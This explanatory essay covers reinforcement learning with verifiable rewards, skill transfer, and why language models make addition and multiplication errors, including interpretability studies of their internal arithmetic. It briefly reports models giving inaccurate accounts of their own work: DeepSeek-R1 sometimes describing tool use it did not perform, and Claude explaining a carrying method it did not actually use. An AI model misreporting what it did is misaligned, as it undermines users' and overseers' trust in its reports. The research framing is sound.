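Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards starts with a problem that has a checkable answer, such as a competition problem whose answer is 204. The model writes several attempts, perhaps eight. A checking program compares each final answer with 204 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. For a programming task, it runs the code against tests instead. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable.

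The Chinese company DeepSeek used this approach for its R1 model in January 2025. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), R1 first imitated a set of worked chains of thought and then went through large-scale reinforcement learning with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. The algorithm rescales these differences and uses them to set the direction and strength of the update. If all eight attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This kind of reinforcement learning therefore works best on problems the model can already solve occasionally, so it depends on the skills that pre-training made fairly strong.

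The resulting change in behaviour can be small. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that a base model solved AIME problems more accurately when researchers replaced a few tokens in its solutions with those its reinforcement-trained version would have chosen. Fixed rules that made the base model write words such as "Wait" more often did not produce the same benefit. The study raises the possibility that the training improves a model's ability to detect when its reasoning has gone wrong, which would be useful well beyond mathematics.

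Mathematics and programming suit this method because a program can check a million attempts against an answer key or a set of tests at almost no cost. Business plans suit it less well because they have no answer key. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* sets out Karpathy's version of the argument. He thinks that whether training can automate a task depends on whether one can verify the result, not on whether one can specify how to do the task. He uses this to explain why people disagree about AI. Some have watched ChatGPT's free voice mode fumble simple questions, while others have watched a paid coding model spend an hour restructuring an entire code base. This example compares different models, one of them outdated, so it exaggerates how uneven either model is.

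Morris and colleagues also hypothesize a link between jaggedness and this kind of training, but they did not measure it. It would be difficult to measure from benchmark scores alone, because mathematics and code are also plentiful on the web and companies have commercial reasons to work on them. Checkable answers are not enough to make a skill strong, since someone also has to decide that the skill is worth training and build the exercises. For example, models still read clock faces much worse than people do, even though the answers can be checked.

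Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher, describes this work in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. A company that wants its model to write a particular programming language, or talk sensibly about a niche in healthcare, may have to find or generate large amounts of relevant data, remove duplicates and poor material, and paraphrase what remains. To teach a model to use a web browser, developers may build many "RL gyms", simulated environments where it can repeatedly practise a narrow set of tasks. Each project strengthens one skill, and how uneven the model's abilities become depends on how far that improvement spreads to other skills.

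### Whether skill in mathematics spreads

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first compared more than 20 openly available reasoning models. Most of those that had improved at mathematics failed to carry the gains over to other fields. Training method was a better predictor of which models succeeded than model size or family. Models trained by reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their other skills, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning.

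Since these models differed in many other ways, Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an Alibaba model that had only been pre-trained, on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with only the final answers to check against. The other learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model in its thinking mode. They then tested both copies on three groups of four benchmarks.

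| Average score (%) | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Tasks needing little reasoning | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

(The published table gives 60.0 for the reinforcement-trained model on other reasoning, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0.)

Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the score on a programming benchmark from 29.7 to 40.6 and on graduate-level science questions from 42.6 to 57.7. This is clear evidence that training on checkable tasks can also help with other tasks. Imitation lowered the programming score to 21.9 and the instruction-following score from 69.2 to 42.3.

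Huan and colleagues asked both models for an email telling a boss that the writer was quitting. They counted the tokens that the original model would have ranked differently, and found 14 in the reinforcement-trained model's reply and 158 in the other's. Many of the 158 were words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", habits from solving mathematics problems that don't belong in a resignation email. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, which may be why the training changes less of how it writes about everything else.

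The evidence that training on mathematics improves performance on tasks needing little reasoning is weaker than the averages suggest. The study's transfer index divides the percentage gain on other tasks by the percentage gain in mathematics, and for this group it is 29%. Most of that comes from one benchmark of questions in a conversation, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. Without it, the index would be about 5%. A score of 10 is so low that the original model was probably failing to give answers in the expected form, and any training that rewards a clear final answer might have fixed this. The gain in following instructions was only 0.8 points. Still, the model did not get worse at any of the four tasks, whereas training by imitation made it worse at one or more of them.

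These results come from one mid-sized model of 2025, and all the tests were narrow tasks. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, looked for transfer between less similar tasks. They gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80 programming problems to solve in ordinary languages and in five deliberately strange ones. In one of these, Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning, and in another, Shakespeare, programs are written as plays. Developers have no commercial reason to build practice environments for such languages, so a high score would be good evidence that programming skill spreads without targeted practice.

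The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the strange languages, even with full documentation, the best score was 11.2%, which GPT-5.4 reached in Befunge-98 after several rounds of error messages. No model solved any problems in Whitespace. Showing the models three solved examples raised scores by an average of 0.8 points.

Sharma and Chopra attribute the collapse largely to unfamiliarity, and point out that GitHub, the main site for sharing code, has 684,596 projects labelled Python and only 2,028 for Brainfuck, the most common of the five. But the inventors of these languages also meant them to be hard, and good human programmers struggle with them too. The models' results do not follow rarity closely either: Whitespace has 125 projects and Befunge-98 only 86, yet the models did best in Befunge-98. The experiment shows that skill in Python is not enough to program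 in these languages from a manual, but it cannot show how much of the shortfall is due to rarity.

### Filling the gaps one by one

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in autumn 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this a very fundamental problem, according to The Yale Review. Ng largely agrees that people generalise better. He writes in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that a typical person has seen far less text and practised far less with computers than a leading model, yet can handle a far wider range of tasks. He suggests that people may benefit from continuous learning from feedback, among other mechanisms that nobody yet understands. But he expects piecemeal improvement, together with the limited generalisation that models do show, to keep driving rapid progress.

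So the disagreement is mostly about whether training on more tasks can make up for poor generalisation. It probably can for a job made up of recurring tasks, such as processing invoices, because developers can list most of the tasks and build an environment for each. Integrated competence is harder to train this way because it is needed in combinations of circumstances that nobody has listed, and a model that needs separate practice for each will always encounter new ones.

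ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that a player must work out without instructions, is one of the few tests aimed at this ability. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Both models repeatedly mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks, and wasted its moves as a result. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the foundation's standard harness. A rise of that size within months makes it unlikely that poor generalisation puts such games permanently out of reach. The score would be better evidence of generalisation if OpenAI disclosed how many similar games Astra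 had practised on.

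## Where language models go wrong when they add numbers

Addition has both advantages that made language models good at programming. School textbooks explain the procedure, and a program can generate and mark as many exercises as a developer wants. Yet *AI-rithmetic*, a Google study by Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), found that leading models of 2024 and 2025 could not reliably add long numbers.

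The prompts had the form "What is A + B? Write just the answer." Both numbers were random and had the same number of digits, from 1 to 100. Each model got 100 problems at each length, or 10,000 in all. A reply passed if any number in it was the correct sum, with or without commas. Several other prompts did not produce significantly better results. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model Gemma 3 27B, and also Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ability to run code.

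Without code, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, though models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones. Most models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Bie and colleagues do not report how much hidden reasoning the models did before replying, which makes these results harder to compare with later ones.

### Shifted numbers and borderline carries

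At school, people learn to write one number under the other with the units aligned, add each column from the right, and carry a 1 whenever a column reaches 10. Most of the models' wrong answers look like the result of one of two mistakes in this procedure, though the models may not use it.

One error is operand misalignment, in which the answer matches the sum you would get if one of the numbers were shifted before adding. For example, the correct sum of 555555 and 123456 is 679011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched a sum with one number shifted by up to ten places. They didn't require the remaining digits to match because models tend to make further errors later in the answer. About one in 50,000 random answers would pass this check.

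The other slip is an error at a close carry, a column whose digits, plus any carry from the right, sum to 9 or 10. In 10 + 19, the units sum to 9, so nothing carries and the answer is 29. A model that carries anyway will start its answer with a 3. In 11 + 19, the units sum to 10, so the answer is 30, but a model that misses the carry will start with a 2. This kind of error usually leaves most of the digits correct, while a shift makes nearly all of them wrong.

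Misaligned numbers and mistakes on close carries account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude mostly made carry mistakes, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. Some of the remaining errors were runaway answers, which were at least 50% too long and sometimes had thousands of digits. More than a third of GPT-5's errors fit neither main kind, so the explanation is less complete for GPT-5 than for the other two models.

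Close carries are hard partly because a model writes its answer from left to right, while carries move from right to left. The sum of 44444 and 55555 is 99999, but the sum of 44445 and 55555 is 100000. Adding 1 in the last column changes every digit of the answer, and a model that writes only the answer must determine the first digit before writing the others.

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. They gave it 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. Its wrong digits were mostly off by one, and they clustered where the amount from the columns to the right was just above or below the point at which the carry changes. This is good supporting evidence because both the model and the task were different.

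A model can get every sum right on a large test and still have trouble with a long run of columns whose digits sum to 9, just short of a carry. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) describes an AI agent that wrote an addition procedure directly into the weights of two small Qwen models. All ten versions correctly answered 3,000 test sums with numbers of up to 30 digits. Yet according to the reports on all ten, a run of five to eight of these columns can cause errors. In random sums, about one column in ten has digits that sum to 9, so a run of five starts at any given column about once in 100,000 times. If the test numbers were random, there was only about a 30% chance that any of the 3,000 sums contained such a run.

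### How tokens divide a number

The size of the shift depends on how a model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, handles digits. GPT-5's tokenizer splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, and any one or two digits left over form a shorter token at the end. It splits 123456 into 123 and 456, and 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7. The token 123 stands for 123,000 in the shorter number and 1,230,000 in the longer one, so its value depends on how many digits come after it.

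GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the length of the numbers was divisible by three, so that every token held three digits. GPT-4o also divides numbers into three-digit tokens, and Claude Opus 4.1 appears to as well, since Anthropic's token counter goes up by one for every three digits. For all three models, the rate of misalignment rose and fell in a cycle of three digits. GPT-4o and Claude also shifted numbers most often by three places, the width of a full token. The Gemini and Gemma models, which have one token per digit, showed no such cycle and typically shifted numbers by one place.

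Models with single-digit tokens tended to make more misalignment errors overall, so Bie and colleagues don't conclude that models should use one token per digit. A 100-digit number takes 100 single-digit tokens but only 34 tokens in GPT-5, so perhaps there are more places to miscount. Grouping digits in threes may therefore help, and the harm may come from mixing long and short tokens. The comparison can't settle this, because the models came from different companies and differed in many other ways.

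Singh and Strouse (2024) found that GPT-4 added more accurately when separators forced it to group digits from the right. Commas, as in 1,234,567, put the hundreds, tens and units in the last group however long the number is.

### Why a small error rate ruins a long sum

Suppose a model gets every ordinary column right but makes a mistake at each close carry with probability p, independently of what happened at the others. It gets one close carry right with probability 1 − p, two with probability (1 − p)², and all n of them with probability

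P(correct sum) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.02 and a sum has 15 close carries, the probability that the model gets the sum right is 0.98¹⁵, or about 0.74. So a model that handles 98% of close carries correctly still gets about a quarter of these sums wrong. When the numbers are random, roughly one column in five is a close carry, so a sum with 15 of them is about 75 digits long. The same model would get 92% of 20-digit sums and 67% of 100-digit sums right.

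The formula also predicts where the first error will occur. The probability that a model gets exactly i close carries right and then fails at the next one is p(1 − p)ⁱ. To test this, Bie and colleagues selected problems with exactly 15 close carries and excluded those where a model made another kind of mistake. They set p for each model so that the predicted error rate matched the observed one, which means that only the position of the first error tests the formula, since the overall accuracy fits automatically.

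The prediction was very close for Gemma 3 27B and roughly right for most of the others. Several models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry, which fits with their greater accuracy on the lowest digits. This may be because few columns are left to look ahead to at that end of the number. So p is not quite constant within a sum. The formula also does not cover misalignment.

These errors mostly reflect unreliability. A model that handles 14 close carries correctly and fails on the fifteenth evidently can carry most of the time. If the failures are independent, another attempt at the same sum should often succeed. The study did not test this, because it gave each model each problem only once, and GPT-5's dependence on length shows that chance does not fully explain the errors.

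Someone who knows these patterns can make fairly good predictions. GPT-5 should do better on 60-digit numbers than on 61-digit ones, and a sum with many close carries is more likely to go wrong than one of the same length with few. Nobody would have guessed either fact from GPT-5's skill at harder mathematics, because a person adding a sixty-first digit just works one more column, and people learn to carry long before they can write a proof.

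Even knowing how a model adds may not help much in predicting how it multiplies. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplications without letting them write out steps. When Qwen3.5-2B multiplied two-digit numbers, 92.7% of its wrong tens digits had the same parity as the right digit (both even or both odd). Chance would give about 44%, because only four of the nine possible wrong digits have the same parity as the right one. Its errors did not cluster at borderline carries. Similar-sized models from Meta and Google did not show this parity pattern, but they got so many products wrong that it might have been hard to see.

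### Writing out the steps

Writing out the steps should help with both kinds of addition error. A model that works column by column can match up the digits explicitly, start at the right, and write down each carry before using it.

The benefit of step-by-step reasoning depends on how the model was trained. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tested three successive versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on sums of two, four and six digits. The first version was trained to imitate example answers, the second was also trained on preferences between answers, and the final one also went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy significantly only in the final version, by 6.2 percentage points, and that gain was not significantly larger than the first version's.

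Dalton also gave each version the steps another version had written. All three did best with steps from the final version, which suggests that the last stage of training improved the model's ability to write steps more than its ability to use them. The 6.2-point figure probably overstates the benefit to a user, because it covers only problems on which the model finished its reply both with and without steps. On six-digit sums, the final version often did not finish its reply.

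More reasoning can also lower accuracy on easy problems. In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) compared Gemini 3 at its lowest and highest thinking levels on a range of number tasks, including arithmetic, comparison and conversion. With more thinking, accuracy rose from 63.4% to 85.0% on longer inputs. On shorter ones it fell from 92.5% to 86.4%, and an average request used 21.3 times as many tokens. Some of Ni's other results look odd. For example, Gemini at its lowest level solved only 26.4% of a set of school word problems, which may reflect problems with answer format. The direction of these effects is therefore more credible than their exact size.

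The newest models do much better on plain sums. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave leading models 20 sums at each of five lengths on 31 October 2026. The models used a high reasoning setting, with up to 32,768 tokens for reasoning and answer combined. The description of the test mentions no tools. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 20.

| Digits per number | 10 | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
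|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20 | 20 | 17 | 6 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The first three models made no mistakes at the lengths that Bie and colleagues had tested. It is unclear how much of this is due to better models and how much to more reasoning. The test was also small, so a model that fails one sum in ten would still get 20 out of 20 about 12% of the time. But the improvement is too large to be mostly luck. GPT-6.1 Sol's 40 longest sums would have contained about 5,200 close carries. If each of its three wrong answers came from a single bad carry, p was about 0.0006, roughly 35 times smaller than in the worked example.

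Eight of Gemini's eleven failures at 1,000 digits happened because it ran out of tokens. The limit allowed about 33 tokens per column, including the answer, which left little room for writing out each step. A user would notice a missing answer, but GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 finished well within the limit and gave wrong sums that looked just like their correct ones. Each wrong sum had between 1 and 637 incorrect digits. A bad carry could explain a single wrong digit and a shifted number could explain hundreds, but Mohsenvand did not classify the errors.

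Testing more sums cannot rule out such errors. Mohsenvand proves that no finite set of tests can guarantee that a model is right at every length when it can read its own earlier steps, as it does in a chain of thought. For any such set, one can construct a model that passes every test but fails on a longer problem.

Mohsenvand's own system, Sketchpad, avoids this problem by limiting the model's input. Ordinary software lays the numbers out in columns and passes one column at a time to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model with extra training for the task. Each column contains a carry, an upper digit and a lower digit. The carry is either 1 or blank, and each of the other two places holds one of ten digits or a blank, so there are only 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 cases. If the model gets all of them right and the software works correctly, the sum will be right at any length. Sketchpad solved all 100 sums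 in the comparison, while the same model without the extra training solved none. Misalignment cannot occur because the software lines up the digits, and the 242 cases include every possible close carry.

### Handing the sum to a program

A much simpler remedy is to have the model use a calculator or run a line of code, since a computer can add whole numbers of any practical length exactly. The model still has to call the tool, copy the numbers into it, and copy the result out.

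In Bie and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution was the only system whose accuracy stayed close to 100%. It usually added the numbers with a short Python script. Its errors occurred when it didn't run code or miscopied the sum the code returned. For an exact total, it therefore helps to ask for code explicitly and compare the program's output with the reply.

Models are bad at judging when they need a calculator. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) reports results on GSM-Hard, a set of school word problems with large numbers. Using a calculator corrected some of every model's wrong answers. But GPT-5.5, GPT-OSS and a Mistral model did not use it in many cases where it would have helped, while Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 used it on almost all the problems where it brought no benefit. GPT-5.5 rarely reported needing the calculator, and sometimes used it even while reporting no need.

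The wording of the instructions can also decide whether a model uses a tool at all. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) let models choose between solving an arithmetic problem directly and calling a calculator. Gemma 3 never called the calculator when given the system prompt for Qwen3, so it needed a separate one.

Some reasoning models use code but don't rely on it. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) reports that they tended to work through complex calculations in words before writing any code, and then often checked the program's result the same way. This wastes tokens and brings back the kind of calculation the code was supposed to replace. To prevent this, the researchers interrupted the model when it began a long calculation in words and inserted a sentence suggesting Python, followed by the opening of a code block.

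Even when a reply mentions using a tool, the model may not have run one. *Large Language Model enabled Mathematical Modeling* (2025) describes this happening occasionally when DeepSeek-R1 wrote programs for planning problems. The tool in that study looked up documentation and did no arithmetic, so the result doesn't show how often models invent a calculator's output.

Training can make a model much better at using exact arithmetic when it is needed. Mohsenvand built a version of Sketchpad that holds a conversation and calls the column procedure when a reply requires it. Given four examples in its prompt, the original small model called the procedure in 81% of the cases that needed it. After training, it did so in 99%. The trained model set up the right calculation for 92.8% of word problems, so the procedure received the wrong calculation about 7% of the time. But training also lowered the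 model's score on 1,069 new school problems from 54.9% to 49.1%, and the model did worse both when it called the procedure and when it answered directly.

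## How a model computes a sum internally

When a language model answers a sum without a tool or written steps, it uses a procedure it learned in training. Nobody designed that procedure, unlike a pocket calculator's, so researchers have to work it out from the activity inside the network.

Most layers of a model combine attention with a feed-forward network. Attention passes information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the equals sign in "226 − 68 =" can receive information about both numbers. The feed-forward network then transforms the information at each token using thousands of units called neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in its input. To find which components matter for a calculation, researchers use activation patching. They run the model on "21 + 17 =" and record one component's activity, then run the model on "226 − 68 =" with the recorded activity in place of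 the component's own. If the model becomes less likely to answer 158, that component contributed to the answer.

### Rules of thumb in single neurons

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) used this method on four open models: Llama 3 in two sizes, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Every number in the problems was a single token, so the models did not have to line up digits. In the smaller Llama model, a few attention components copied the numbers and the operator to the equals sign, and feed-forward neurons in the second half of the network produced the answer. About 1.5% of the neurons in each layer, roughly 200, were enough to get most answers right.

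Most of these neurons followed a simple rule. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it made every answer in that range more likely. Others responded to the numbers in the problem, for instance when the first number was even. The model needs several such rules to single out an answer like 158. For example, if one rule favours results from 150 to 180, another those from 140 to 160, and a third those ending in 8, only 158 fits all three.

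Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", which they place between a general algorithm and memorised answers. They matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule, then switched off the neurons for one type at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. It did not fall to zero, partly because the remaining rules still favoured the right answer.

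The problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, so a lack of applicable rules does not seem to explain its errors. However, the neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer on the problems it got wrong. This comparison used only 50 problems of each kind, and the difference was small. The rule types are also partly the researchers' own description, since they defined the types by looking at patterns of activity and counted a neuron as a match if it overlapped sufficiently with a pattern.

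### Numbers as positions on dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found more order in some of the same models. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Much of the models' internal representation of a number a fits this formula:

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

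The first term places the number on a line. Each pair of cosine and sine terms places it on a circle, where its position repeats every T numbers. A point that moves along a line while going round a circle traces a helix, hence the name. C is a matrix that converts these nine values into the much longer lists of numbers the model uses.

Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, just as nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. On the dial that repeats every 10, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. They add up to 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, and half a turn is the position of the last digit 5. On the dial that repeats every 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. Dials that repeat more often add precision, because 95 and 96 are almost in the same place on the dial that repeats every 100 but a tenth of a turn apart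 on the one that repeats every 10.

To check that GPT-J uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with the wrong first number and inserted the fitted helix for the right one. At best, this raised the correct answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's complete representation and 3.09 when they inserted an ordinary polynomial fit with as many terms. They also found that attention in layers 9 to 14 mostly moves the two numbers' helices to the last token, feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the total, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

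This account does not yet explain how the model combines the two helices. The researchers suspect that it uses the trigonometric identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, but they could not isolate that calculation. The account also fits the most accurate model least well. Llama got 98.0% of the sums right, compared with 80.5% for GPT-J and 77.2% for Pythia, but the helix for the total had less influence on the answer in Llama than in the other two models.

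The rules and the dials may well be two descriptions of the same machinery. A neuron that responds to the dial with a period of 10 will be active for a particular last digit, and Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as following a rule about last digits. If this interpretation is right, the bag of heuristics is more organised than its name suggests. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with values calculated from the helix, the neurons retained about 75% of the performance they gave with their real inputs. Kantamneni and Tegmark also accept that the dials may be only one of several methods a model uses at once.

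### How Claude adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chatbot model. The researchers built a substitute network that imitates the model but has easier-to-interpret components, called features, and traced how these features influence one another.

For 36 + 59, the model follows two paths in parallel. One uses the numbers' approximate sizes to estimate a total of about 92. In the other, a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 leads to a result ending in 5. If the estimate narrows the total to between 88 and 97, for example, the last digit identifies the answer as 95. The last-digit feature was also active in text that did not look like arithmetic, such as journal references in which the year could be worked out from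 the volume number.

When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers had found no carrying step in the model. Claude probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but learned to add by predicting the results of sums. Nothing in that training required its explanation to match its method. An explanation that a model gives after answering is therefore poor evidence of how it computed the answer.

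This does not mean that Claude was lying, which would require it to know its real method and hide it. Steps written before an answer can change it, as they did in Dalton's experiment, but here Claude answered first and explained afterwards. The evidence is also limited to short sums in one model, studied through a substitute network. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

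### A carry signal near its threshold

In June 2026, Wen and colleagues proposed a noisy quantisation model to explain why Qwen3-4B makes off-by-one errors when adding three ten-digit numbers. In their account, Qwen3-4B estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and rounds it down to get each carry, rather than calculating the carry as a whole number. The carry can be wrong when the estimate falls close to a rounding boundary.

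For any column, let r₁ be the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The carry potential is

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Take the hundreds column of 123 + 392 + 136. The tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives a carry of 1, which is correct. Now suppose the network's estimate of Φ is slightly off, by a random amount with a standard deviation of σ. It will produce the wrong carry whenever the error pushes the estimate past a whole number. If δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, the probability of this is

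P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The first term covers carries that are too low and the second covers carries that are too high.

With a best-fit σ of about 0.05, the formula accounts for 80% of the variation in Qwen3-4B's rate of off-by-one errors (R² = 0.80). At this σ, a potential of 1.51 is about ten standard deviations from either threshold and almost never causes an error, while a potential of 1.96 causes one 21% of the time. The formula also fitted Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B-IT, with an R² of about 0.7. σ rose to 0.12 when Qwen3-4B added four numbers and to 0.25 when it added five. With a σ of 0.25, even a potential of 1.5, which is as far from a threshold as possible, produces a wrong carry about 5% of the time.

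A good fit does not prove that the network contains such a quantity, but the researchers also intervened. They found the direction in which the final layer's activity changes between a carry of 1 and a carry of 2, and pushed the activity along it. This could change an output of 4 to 5, or 5 to 4. Of the four examples they describe in detail, the two near a threshold changed after a push of 0.1 or 0.3, while the two far from a threshold needed about 0.5.

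Small classifiers, called probes, were trained to read the column's digit sum and the carry from the final layer. The digit calculated from the two probe readings was right 86.7% of the time. Replacing the probe's carry with the true carry raised accuracy to 96.0%, while replacing only the probe's digit sum with the true one raised it to 90.5%. The model had mostly added the digits in the column correctly but was less reliable on the carry.

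The "noise" is a random term that stands for whatever makes one sum harder than another with the same carry potential. In these experiments the model always chose its most probable token, so it would normally repeat a mistake if given the same sum again. Asking again would help only if something else changed, such as the wording of the prompt or the steps the model wrote out.

### Imprecise attention among similar digits

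A long number also gives a model many nearly identical tokens to keep apart. At each step of an addition, it needs one digit from each number and a carry, and should ignore the rest. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue that attention does not ignore the rest completely. Small contributions from irrelevant digits add up until they are large enough to change the output. From this they derive a formula for the probability that the whole answer is correct:

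accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here c is the length of the task, such as the number of digits, r is a noise rate, and q is roughly the number of directions in which the output can go wrong. Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version. The ratio is the probability that the sum of q squared, normally distributed errors stays below a threshold. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to

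accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

With r at 0.004, close to the fitted value for DeepSeek R1 on ordinary addition, the formula gives an accuracy of almost 100% for 5-digit numbers, 92% for 10 digits, 46% for 20 and 14% for 40. Accuracy stays nearly perfect for short numbers, then drops quickly. A formula with a fixed chance of error at every digit would predict a decline from the start, and Raju and Netrapalli report that it fitted their data poorly. Bie and colleagues found roughly independent errors at close carries, but this conflicts less than it seems to with that result, because they tested where the first error occurred, not how accuracy changed with length.

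Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all in thinking mode. The eight tasks included addition, multiplication, reversing a list and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The curves fit the results well in most cases, but not at all for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy changed erratically with the length of the numbers. The researchers then wrote a prompt that avoided the word "addition" and broke the task into operations on lists of digits. With this prompt, Pro's results followed the curve. The researchers suspect that Pro had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths.

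The same prompt reduced DeepSeek R1's noise rate, r, from 0.0039 to 0.00098, about a quarter of its earlier value. Because the formula multiplies r by the square of the length, the model should then handle numbers about twice as long with similar accuracy.

The formula describes the models' accuracy better than it identifies what causes it. It uses c² on the assumption that errors from different tokens reinforce one another, but a version with c, which assumes that they partly cancel, fitted equally well overall. The fitted values of q range from 0.24 to about 14. Even Pro's successful run with prescribed steps gave a q of 0.56, which is hard to interpret as a number of directions. The experiments also measured only the models' answers, not their attention.

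Their best evidence that attention causes the errors comes from labelling the digits. One multiplication prompt had Gemini 2.5 Flash first write each number as a polynomial, which labelled the thousands digit with x³, for example. Flash then did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt, and its noise rate fell from 0.022 to 0.0038. One would expect this improvement if the model had been confusing similar digits, but the new prompt also spelled out more intermediate steps, which may account for some of it.

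### Why multiplication is harder in the middle

In long multiplication, the amount of work per column varies. If a and b are four-digit numbers with digits numbered from 0 on the right, column k of the product starts from the sum

s(k) = Σ a(i) × b(k − i)

When two four-digit numbers are multiplied by hand, the columns contain 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 single-digit products, before any carries. The last digit of the answer depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and a rough estimate of size often gives the first digit. Neither shortcut works for the middle digits. The column with four products depends on all eight digits of the two numbers and on the carry from the columns to its right.

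Carries also become much larger in multiplication. The carry potential stays below 3 when a model adds three numbers, but it reaches 17 in 99 × 99. Bolton and colleagues tested the noisy quantisation formula on products of two-digit numbers in Qwen3.5-2B and got an R² of −1.74. A negative value means the formula predicted the errors worse than assuming the average error rate everywhere. Accuracy was still generally lower on problems with more carries.

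Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers differed from the right ones by only 1.1% on average, so they were usually about the right size. In the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, 64% and 85% of its wrong digits were off by one, as in addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark's dials may explain why its wrong tens digits mostly had the right parity, because a digit that is off by two is still in the right place on the dial with a period of 2. Bolton and colleagues suggest something similar but did not look inside the models. Keeping parity isn't a sign of better multiplication, since the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B kept it less often (in 69.5% of its wrong tens digits) but got more products right (60.8% compared with 56.4%).

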